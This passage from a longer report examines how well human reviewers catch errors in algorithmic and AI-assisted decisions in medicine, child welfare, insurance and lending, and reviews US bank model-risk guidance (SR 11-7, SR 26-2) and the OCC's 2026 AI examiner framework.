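weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

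A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk in which the weight was about 0.54. In their own experiment, they used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's first one. AI advice could shift an underwriter's judgement in this way on every file without her ever accepting a recommendation outright, and an override log would record each of her decisions as independent.

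### Loan officers and recruiters

Several experiments outside medicine have found people ignoring the software. The largest comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had earlier either played a game of repaying money or added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

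Some participants had no AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

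Yet the generic model still changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants had somewhat favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could make them discriminate. They were also just as likely to follow it as to follow the fair model. A low rate of agreement therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because if a model favours the same group in every case, a small influence on each decision is enough to change the overall result. The stakes were a few euros, and a bank's own staff might behave differently with real loans.

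*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests why results differ. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found none tested experts on work like their own. The experiments with radiologists and doctors show that expertise doesn't remove automation bias, but rates from online participants probably overstate it for professionals.

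*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses field data on loan officers, but it measures profit instead of how often they accept wrong advice. The officers work for a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online, typically for about 30 minutes, and decides. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit they estimated those loans would have made under the AI's terms.

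On average, the officers added profit. They added more when their notes mentioned information that wasn't easily available to the AI, such as the outlook for the business or support from the borrower's family. They added less during the busiest hours, around national holidays and when the borrower came from the officer's home town. They also added less when they asked for hard data the AI had already processed, which the researchers treat as a sign of distrust. The data cover only approved loans, so they can't show whether officers were right to refuse people the AI would have accepted.

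Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta with 428 lenders who relied on a machine-generated credit model. The lenders offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. Half received extra freedom to depart from the model, and on average their credit risk fell further. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. Review seems to be most useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

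None of these experiments tested underwriters or claims physicians. Former Cigna employees described how fast doctors signed denials, but not how many of the denials were wrong, so their accounts don't provide a rate either. An insurer that quotes a figure for automation bias among its reviewers should be able to show that it measured it, because a figure borrowed from radiology would be little better than a guess.

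### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose a model is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability d. When it is right, she spoils its answer with probability o. The accuracy of the model and the reviewer together is then

p(1 − o) + (1 − p)d

If p = 0.9, d = 0.3 and o = 0.05, the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewer wrongly changes 45 of them. The model is wrong in the other 100, and she corrects 30. Together they get 885 right, 15 fewer than the model alone.

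Review improves on the model only if (1 − p)d is greater than po. Rearranged, the condition is

d/o > p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the right side is 9, so the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In this example, she is six times as likely. The table shows what happens if she reviews models of different quality in the same way.

| Model alone | d/o must exceed | Model and reviewer together |
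|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The reviewer adds 5.5 points to the worst model and takes more than 4 points away from the best. If a firm upgrades its model and leaves the review unchanged, a useful check can become harmful. In practice, d and o would change too. If Dell'Acqua is right, reviewers will make less effort with a better model, so d will fall, although o may also fall because they override less.

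The mammogram experiment gives real values for d and o. The suggestions were right in 28 of the last 40 cases, so p is 0.7 and the ratio must exceed 2.3.

| Radiologists | d | o | d/o | Together, against 70% for the suggestions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.198 | 0.203 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 0.248 | 0.187 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 0.455 | 0.177 | 2.6 | 71% |

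Only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the suggestions. The high values of o are probably partly due to the scale, on which competent radiologists often disagree by one grade.

A firm can easily miss this kind of loss. If its reviewers are right 85% of the time without the model and 88.5% of the time with it, the firm can truthfully say that AI has made its staff more accurate, even though the model alone would have been right 90% of the time. Most of the trials described above compare people with AI against people without it, so they can't be used to detect this loss.

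The 30 corrections outweigh the 45 new errors if correcting a wrong refusal of care does more than one and a half times as much good as making a correct decision wrong does harm. A hospital might then accept the lower accuracy.

It could also do better by choosing which cases to review. Suppose the model flags 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain. It is right in 60% of those and in 97.5% of the other 800, which still makes 900 in total. If the same reviewer sees only the 200 flagged cases, she raises the number right among them from 120 to 138, and the total rises to 918. A bank that refers its middle band to credit officers gets this benefit only if the model is less reliable inside the band.

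Estimating d is difficult because it requires many cases with known answers. At p = 0.9, a firm needs 1,000 such cases to find 100 wrong recommendations, and an estimate of 0.3 based on those 100 could be off by about 9 percentage points either way. At p = 0.99, it needs 10,000 cases to find the same number. Planting wrong recommendations is quicker, but reviewers who find many of them may become more alert than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

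### What reduces automation bias

The remedy with the most direct evidence is a warning that varies from case to case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 doctors trained in AI, who diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

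Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be large or barely noticeable. The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it can't show which one helped. The paper is a preprint, and the data are not yet public.

A larger doubt is whether three other models would catch the mistakes a model makes on its own. They may readily notice a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a good answer, but language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. The doctor would then see a green light for a wrong answer. The light would also be green if the question were the wrong one, since all the models would be answering it.

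General warnings look weaker. A reviewer who knows that 10% of outputs are wrong still doesn't know which ones to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The European professionals also knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

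There is some evidence from lending for encouraging reviewers to question AI advice. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on real loan decisions. By the formula, though, a firm that copies it should also count how often its staff change correct recommendations to wrong decisions.

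Training is the most popular remedy, but surprisingly little evidence supports it. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent trials suggesting that doctors gain more from language models after structured training, which would help with the distrust that Goh and colleagues may have seen. But using good advice is a different skill from resisting bad advice. To test whether training improves resistance, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people the same wrong recommendations.

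Asking reviewers to judge before they see the advice makes the software's influence easier to measure but doesn't remove it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants interpreted each image before seeing the AI's feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. These losses are smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, where the suggestion came first, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

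In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they had revised their first judgements. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A firm that records first judgements could collect such reasons with little extra effort, and a large share of "I trusted the AI" answers would be a warning sign.

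Explanations have had mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that staff at an Asian microloan company made better loan decisions when they had both a large amount of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. Reviewers need other information to check an explanation against.

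Some systems hide their output when their confidence is low, so the person has to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that hiding the output reduced the harm to clinicians' decisions overall but led them to miss more patients who had the condition. Some clinicians may have taken the missing output as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Displaying "The model is unsure about this patient" would at least rule out that interpretation.

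## Whether reviewers of single cases can detect a wrong target

In most of those experiments, an expert who looked closely could recognise the wrong answer in the advice, but a reviewer has much less to notice when the model's target is wrong.

Take the health insurer that offers a nurse to patients with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. One of its group B patients has a need of 10 and a predicted cost of $7,000, so the system recommends no extra support. The case reviewer sees moderate bills in her file, which make $7,000 a sensible forecast. Over the next year, her care costs exactly $7,000. Meanwhile, a group A patient has a nurse despite having a lower need of 8.

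To see the problem, the reviewer would have to compare the two patients, but she handles them days apart and neither file contains a figure for need. She might notice that the group B patient is quite sick for someone with such small bills, but patients vary. Suppose reviewers could estimate need, and their estimates for patients with a predicted cost of $7,000 averaged 7 in group A and 10 in group B, with a standard deviation of 4 in each. An estimate of 10 would then be unremarkable in either group. An analyst would need about 28 patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large insurer could collect those files in a morning, but a reviewer reading them one at a time is unlikely to see the pattern.

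Experience doesn't help her much either. The patient's bills arrive the next year, but her need never appears in the data, so the only feedback the reviewer gets is that the model was right. If she trusts her instinct and gives the patient a nurse anyway, her record gets worse:

| Reviewer's decision | Judged by cost (threshold $8,000) | Judged by need (threshold 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the recommendation, no nurse | Correct | Wrong |
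| Overrides it, nurse | Wrong | Correct |

In the review formula, her override counts towards o, the rate at which she changes right answers to wrong ones. An insurer that ranks its reviewers by accuracy measured against cost will therefore rank those who never notice a problem highest.

### What reviewers know that the model does not

Reviewers may be able to detect a wrong target because they often know why a particular person doesn't fit. The group B patient's file may contain a note that she missed three appointments because the clinic is two hours away. A reviewer who reads the note and knows that the score predicts cost can work out from this one file why her bills are low. Similarly, an underwriter who knows that a score covers five years will distrust it for an applicant with a slowly progressing kidney disease.

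Both of them need the definition of the target as well as the file. They also can't tell from one file whether they have found an isolated case or one of thousands. But if many reviewers have the same doubt about the same sort of patient, their overrides will cluster, and someone who looks at them together may recognise a fault that no reviewer could see from a single file.

The commercial health score that predicted cost provides a test of whether reviewers of single cases can detect a wrong target. The health system referred patients to doctors, gave the doctors information from the patients' records and insurance claims, and asked them to consider whether each patient would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with the same number chosen by four simulated rules.

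| How patients get into the programme | Black patients' share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' judgement | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Highest predicted number of chronic conditions | 29.2% |

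Doctors' judgement produced a result 0.9 percentage points above a random draw, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have added 8.6 points. The doctors therefore made about a tenth of the correction possible without changing the score. They probably had the information they needed, since a model trained on the hospital's data could identify the sicker patients.

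The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Enrolment depended partly on things the simulations left out, such as which practice a patient attended and whether she lived in a nursing home. The doctors were also judging whether each patient would benefit, which isn't the same as counting illnesses. Still, their review fell far short of making up for the wrong target.

### Evidence from a child welfare hotline

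The nearest field evidence on case reviewers comes from child welfare, rather than insurance, healthcare or finance. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, and their supervisors decide which reports the county investigates. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. Its first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. When the foster care score reached 18, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, although a supervisor could override this.

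For more than a year, a technical fault fed some wrong values into the models, so some reports got the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake.

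The staff weren't following the score blindly, though they accepted more than half of the mistaken marks. But the "correct" score is what the same models would have produced from the right data, so the study shows only that reviewers can catch a bad input. A bad input can be visible in a single file. For example, the tool might count no earlier reports about a family when the county's database, which staff could open, lists several. When the target is wrong, the inputs can all be right and nothing in the file contradicts the score.

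Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, deal more directly with whether reviewers notice a wrong target. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same hotline. The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, and many of them knew that the tool predicted something else. One said that the risk of removal within two years had "very little to do with immediate safety". Another pointed out that the county's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, because only the county could remove a child. A supervisor described teenagers who got high scores when the only complaint was that they skipped school.

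So reviewers of single cases can recognise a doubtful target. It helped that the county's staff had some idea of what the tool predicted, and that on every call they judged immediate danger, which was what they cared about. An insurer's reviewer who sees a number labelled "risk" has neither advantage. It is also debatable whether the target was wrong. The county chose a two-year horizon to make staff consider long-term risk as well as the latest allegation. Some staff thought this useful, but others didn't know how to combine the two.

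Their doubts had little effect on the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory marks, and some staff said they had agreed with scores against their own judgement to avoid criticism. Supervisors had to write down a reason for each override, but staff doubted that anybody used these reasons. Any replies tended to explain why the score was right after all, and some people stopped bothering. In 2018 the county did act on one request, adding the type of allegation to the model's inputs, but it kept the two-year horizon.

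Staff did change the outcome of individual cases, though. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more and no others. Among children who were reported, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated. With staff deciding, the figures were 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points instead of 20. Before the county had the tool, the gap was 11.3 points. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because the needs of the two groups may have differed.

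The scoring problem from the invented insurer also makes it hard to measure whether the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if someone reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child within two years. Suppose a screener sends an investigator to a child in real danger and the family gets help. If nobody reports the child again and the county never removes the child, the screener's decision counts as a mistake. The tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the staff did, but Cheng and colleagues warn that the staff were trying to achieve something different.

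### Whether it helps to know what a score predicts

The hotline studies can't separate the effect of knowing the target from everything else the staff knew. An experiment could isolate the effect of knowing the target by giving two groups of reviewers the same patient files and scores, and telling only one group that the score predicts cost. If the informed reviewers assigned more nurses to group B patients, an insurer would have good reason to state on the screen what the score predicts.

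*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested whether prompting participants to think about information that they had and the model lacked changed how they used its predictions. That prompt concerns the model's inputs rather than its target, and a model can have every relevant input and still predict the wrong thing.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) offers a framework for taking the target into account when designing experiments on people and AI. The framework separates targets that the decision can affect from targets that it can't. For example, the decision to investigate a family can affect foster care placement, because an investigation usually comes before placement. With such a target, researchers can't simply count a reviewer as wrong when her decision and the later outcome disagree, since her decision may have changed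 the outcome.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction, which is the case reviewer's job. He argues that people can't do this reliably, and that the policies therefore give "a false sense of security" about faulty tools and shift the blame for harm from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it.

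One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, but required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

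The part of Green's argument most relevant to wrong targets is that even a perfect reviewer, who follows every accurate prediction and corrects every inaccurate one, leaves in place a tool that should not exist. Her good work also makes the tool harder to criticise. When an algorithm ignores something the decision requires, he wants the agency to change the algorithm or stop using it rather than count on reviewers to override it.

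Green would require two steps before an agency adopts a tool for high-stakes decisions. First, the agency would justify in a written report that an algorithm suits the decision. The report would include evidence that the outcome can be measured validly, since Green counts bad proxies among the limits on a tool's reliability. If staff are to oversee the tool, the agency would also need experiments showing that they can, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

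A year earlier, De-Arteaga and colleagues had concluded more hopefully that people who are free to contradict a tool can protect others from its errors. Green acknowledges their result but contrasts it with studies in which wrong advice misled experts, and with evidence that American judges often override recommendations to release defendants. Hotline staff softened the tool's effects, which supports De-Arteaga and colleagues, but the target remained in place through years of staff objections, which supports Green.

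His proposal has gaps. A justification written before adoption can't reveal a fault that develops later, as when an insurer's predictions start to determine how long patients stay in a nursing home. Banks and private insurers have no city council, so a regulator or a board would have to take over the second step. A written justification can also become a formality as easily as a click can. Requiring experiments is the best protection against that, because a firm can't produce the results without testing its reviewers.

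### Turning overrides into a check

Suppose the health insurer divides 400 patients, 200 each from groups A and B, among 20 reviewers. Each patient has a predicted cost just below $8,000. The reviewers override the recommendation and assign a nurse to 6 patients in group A and 30 in group B. That averages fewer than two overrides per reviewer, so none of them sees a pattern. The insurer learns nothing from the overall override rate of 9%, but the rates by group are 3% and 15%, a gap that would almost never occur by chance.

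To detect a wrong target, the insurer must record the score, the decision and the reason for every case, including those where the reviewer agreed. The list of reasons needs an option such as "the score doesn't measure what matters for this patient", with space to explain why. Reviewers can use that option only if they know what the score predicts. The insurer should also not judge staff by their override counts, or they will stop disagreeing with the score.

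Reading written notes in bulk can be worthwhile. *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022) compared child welfare caseworkers' notes with scores from the risk assessment they used, which more than 30 American states have adopted. The scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about the families' risks.

A cluster of overrides still doesn't prove that the target is wrong, because the reviewers may favour group B. To find out, the insurer could ask doctors who haven't seen the scores or decisions to assess 50 random patients from each group, using laboratory results where possible. If the group B patients are sicker at the same predicted cost, the target is wrong. If they are equally ill, the insurer should check whether its reviewers favour group B.

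The absence of a cluster proves even less. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, this analysis would have found nothing, because the doctors' decisions followed nearly the same racial pattern as the score. The insurer should therefore have doctors assess a random sample at regular intervals, whether or not the overrides look suspicious.

The results should go to the sponsor, because developers can usually improve a model's accuracy on their own authority but may not be free to change its purpose. The sponsor needs the power to suspend the model, pay for better data or choose another target. She should also have to reply in writing by a fixed date, even if she decides to keep the target, and the reviewers who raised the doubt should see her reply.

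## Banks: statement of purpose and independent validation

Doubts about a model's target are more likely to be acted on in an organisation that pays people to question its models. Large American banks employ validators to do this, largely because their supervisors expect it. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), covers a model from its first purpose to its last use, so a bank that applies it has several chances to find a wrong target.

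### A credit model under SR 26-2

Suppose the invented bank offers car loans over four or seven years and wants to decide on applications instantly. The developers propose the usual target, whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within two years, but this doesn't cover the last five years of the longer loan.

According to the agencies, effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The head of consumer lending, who sponsors the model, could write "to predict 90 days of arrears within two years". Nobody could then fault the target by comparing it with the purpose, because she has copied one into the other. If she writes "to identify applicants who can repay a car loan in full", and the bank's car loans run longer than two years, anyone who knows the loan terms can see that the target doesn't cover the whole loan. SR 26-2 does not specify which kind of statement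 to write. The sponsor is the best person to object at this stage, and she needs only the list of loans on offer to do so.

The agencies describe development as "not purely a technical exercise" and encourage developers to consult the model's users. At this bank, the developers should talk to the collections manager, who deals with late payers. She may know that seven-year loans tend to go bad in the third or fourth year, when the car needs repairs and is worth less than the debt. Her evidence is the month in which each past loan first fell behind. The developers can reasonably reply that a seven-year target requires loans at least seven years old, and the bank may have had different customers then. Someone then has to suggest a compromise, and a four-year target might be a fair one.

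A validator then examines the design, including key modelling choices, assumptions and the selection of data. The agencies call this part of validation conceptual soundness. The target is surely a key modelling choice, although SR 26-2 does not name it. The validator can object in writing, but her case is stronger if she trains a second model on a four-year target and lists the applicants whom only one of the two models would approve. For that she needs the older data and a record of the targets the developers rejected.

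In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world. Suppose the validator has the model score applications for 10,000 loans that the bank made more than seven years ago:

| | Four-year loans | Seven-year loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Predicted to fall 90 days behind within two years | 200 | 200 |
| Fell behind within two years | 205 | 195 |
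| First fell behind later | 50 | 355 |
| Fell behind at any time | 255 (5.1%) | 550 (11%) |

The model meets its target, since it predicted 400 early failures and there were 400. But it fails against the purpose of full repayment, because it rates two groups as equally risky when one falls behind more than twice as often. The agencies want banks to judge performance "relative to model objectives and business use", and this wording gives the validator a reason to include the last two rows. If the sponsor defined the objective as two-year arrears, however, the developers can fairly answer that those rows are irrelevant.

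SR 26-2 contains almost nothing about approval, and each bank decides who approves a model. At this bank, a committee does. If the committee sees only a summary with a good accuracy figure, it has no grounds for objecting to the target. If it also saw the table, it could limit the model to four-year loans. The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they recommend that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls, such as closer monitoring or a cap on the model's use.

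After launch, the bank monitors the model for changes in products, customers and markets. Suppose seven-year loans grow from a tenth of new lending to half. The two-year arrears rate stays near 4%, so the monthly report shows no problem. The finance department may be the first to notice one, when losses on older loans exceed its forecasts. It could raise it sooner if the report tracked arrears by loan term for as long as each loan lasts.

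A year later, another manager wants to use the score to decide how much to lend. The agencies advise extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. The bank needs it here because the model predicts arrears on the loans people took, not how their risk would change with a larger loan. A man with a 3% risk on a $15,000 loan might have a 4% or a 15% risk on $30,000. Past records are a poor guide because officers gave the larger loans to people who could afford them. The validator could ask for a trial in which the bank varies the loan size at random, within safe limits, among applicants with similar scores. But she can only ask if she knows about the plan, and a manager who already receives the score every day can put it to a new use without telling her.

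The agencies acknowledge that even a sound model with accurate outputs "can exhibit high model risk if it is misapplied or misused". They seem to have in mind a good model used outside its proper setting, but a model with the wrong target also fits the description from the start.

### Effective challenge and its three conditions

Supervisors call the questioning of a model "effective challenge". Under SR 26-2, the people who challenge a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. The challenge should continue for as long as the bank uses the model.

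Few people at the invented bank meet all three conditions when the subject is the target:

| Person | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer | Knows borrowers, rarely knows modelling | Good, unless her pay depends on approvals | Little |
| Developer | Knows the data and the method | Weak, as he would be criticising his own work | Some |
| Sponsor | Knows what the decision is for | Weak, as she asked for the model | A great deal |
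| Validator | Knows modelling, may never have met a borrower | Good, if she doesn't answer to the sponsor | Depends on the bank |

The validator comes closest, but she may not know that cars lose value faster than seven-year loans shrink, so she should interview credit officers and collections staff as well as read the developers' documents. Her standing in the bank is harder to judge from an organisation chart. A supervisor could ask for a list of every model that the bank changed or abandoned in the past three years because a validator objected to its purpose. An empty list might mean the bank chooses its targets well, but a sceptic would want to see some of the objections that failed.

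The idea predates the current wording. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, based effective challenge on "incentives, competence, and influence". Incentives are a broader condition than independence, because the guidance connects them to pay and company culture as well as to separation from the developers.

SR 11-7 also explains why a bank shouldn't rely on a model's users to challenge it. Users may stay quiet if the model barely affects their results, or if they expect a change to lose them business. They tend to focus on whatever affects their measured performance or pay, and are less likely to question a result that favours them. For example, if the head of consumer lending earns a bonus based on this year's loan volume and early arrears, a two-year target suits her because the losses on seven-year loans arrive after the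 bonus. SR 11-7 therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line too. In SR 26-2, the agencies still welcome users' questions but have dropped this warning.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions in detail. The table draws on both that comparison and the texts themselves.

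| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Stand-in data | Banks should identify, justify and document it | No equivalent |
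| Overrides | Banks should analyse them | No equivalent |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Status | Banks should bring their policies into line with it | No enforceable standards, and no criticism for non-compliance |

The row on stand-in data matters most when a model has the wrong target. The 2011 sentence comes from a passage about the data developers use and was probably meant mainly for inputs. But two-year arrears are a stand-in for the ability to repay, so a validator could cite the sentence to demand a written justification for using them. She now has to rely on the more general advice on key modelling choices. The loss of override analysis also makes a wrong target harder to detect, because a cluster of overrides can be the first sign of one.

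SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk, a change that has attracted less attention than the exclusion of AI. Read literally, the new definition counts an applicant's loss only if it ends up costing the bank money. An applicant who is reliable but wrongly refused by a model may lose the car she needs to get to work, while the bank loses some interest it never knew it could earn. The definition of a model is narrower too, and now excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could argue that its score is a model but that "refuse everyone above 12%" is just a rule, and so validate the prediction without validating the action that follows from it.

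A validator who meets resistance can no longer warn that examiners will criticise the bank for ignoring the guidance. The agencies can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

Supporters of the change think the old regime had become more burdensome than its purpose required. OCC (2026), the news release announcing the change, presents it as part of a wider effort to cut unnecessary burden and examine banks according to risk. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more prescriptively than its writers intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already begun to respond, as ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reported that the agency would stop giving these banks negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly they validated their models.

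The supporters have a point, because a validator who repeats the same tests for the examiner each year has less time to ask whether the target makes sense. It is unclear whether banks will use the freedom to examine targets more closely or just employ fewer validators.

Critics have focused on what the new text leaves out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, agrees that a framework for statistical models suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The columnist also doubts that the word "guidance" settles much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The columnist expects examiners to keep asking banks what their effective challenge consists of.

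### Generative AI in lending

SR 26-2 covers a regression that a bank trains on past arrears, but not a language model that a credit officer asks to read an applicant's bank statements and judge whether he can afford the loan, even though the prompt is now the closest thing to a target. The agencies say they excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which can act with some autonomy, because both are novel and changing fast. They leave banks to work out suitable controls from their existing governance practices. Stanley (2026) stresses in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have a duty to address the risks.

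In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance, the agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request in June as still only planned, though examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending. By late November 2026, the agencies seem to have issued neither the request nor a binding rule on AI models. The FDIC published a request for information, but it concerned examinations of banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

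The OCC instead wrote a framework for its own examiners and released it on November 4 with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the American government's term for AI.) Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes 16 components under six headings, one of which is purpose and permitted use. An examiner can check who may use a system, what data it may reach, when it must pass a case to a person, and whether its use has drifted. These are mostly limits on what the system may do. A language model can stay within all of them and still assess only whether an applicant can afford the first year of payments on a seven-year loan.

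The framework is stronger on case review. A reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action, and the OCC recognises that approving large numbers of cases can weaken oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough when a new prompt or a vendor's update can change how a system behaves.

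The OCC's AI examiner framework doesn't bind banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from the framework isn't in itself grounds for a formal supervisory finding, but a bank may need purpose statements and records of interventions to show that its oversight works. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had usable tools even before the framework appeared.

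Many smaller banks answer to state agencies as well as federal ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the states supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. For a bank with well below $30 billion in assets, these questions may matter more than SR 26-2.

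### When a vendor chose the target

A bank that buys a model usually also accepts the vendor's choice of what to predict. The best-known American credit scores, for example, predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any credit account within about two years. A lender that uses one for a seven-year car loan has accepted both the shorter period and the inclusion of other accounts, perhaps without anyone at the bank having discussed either.

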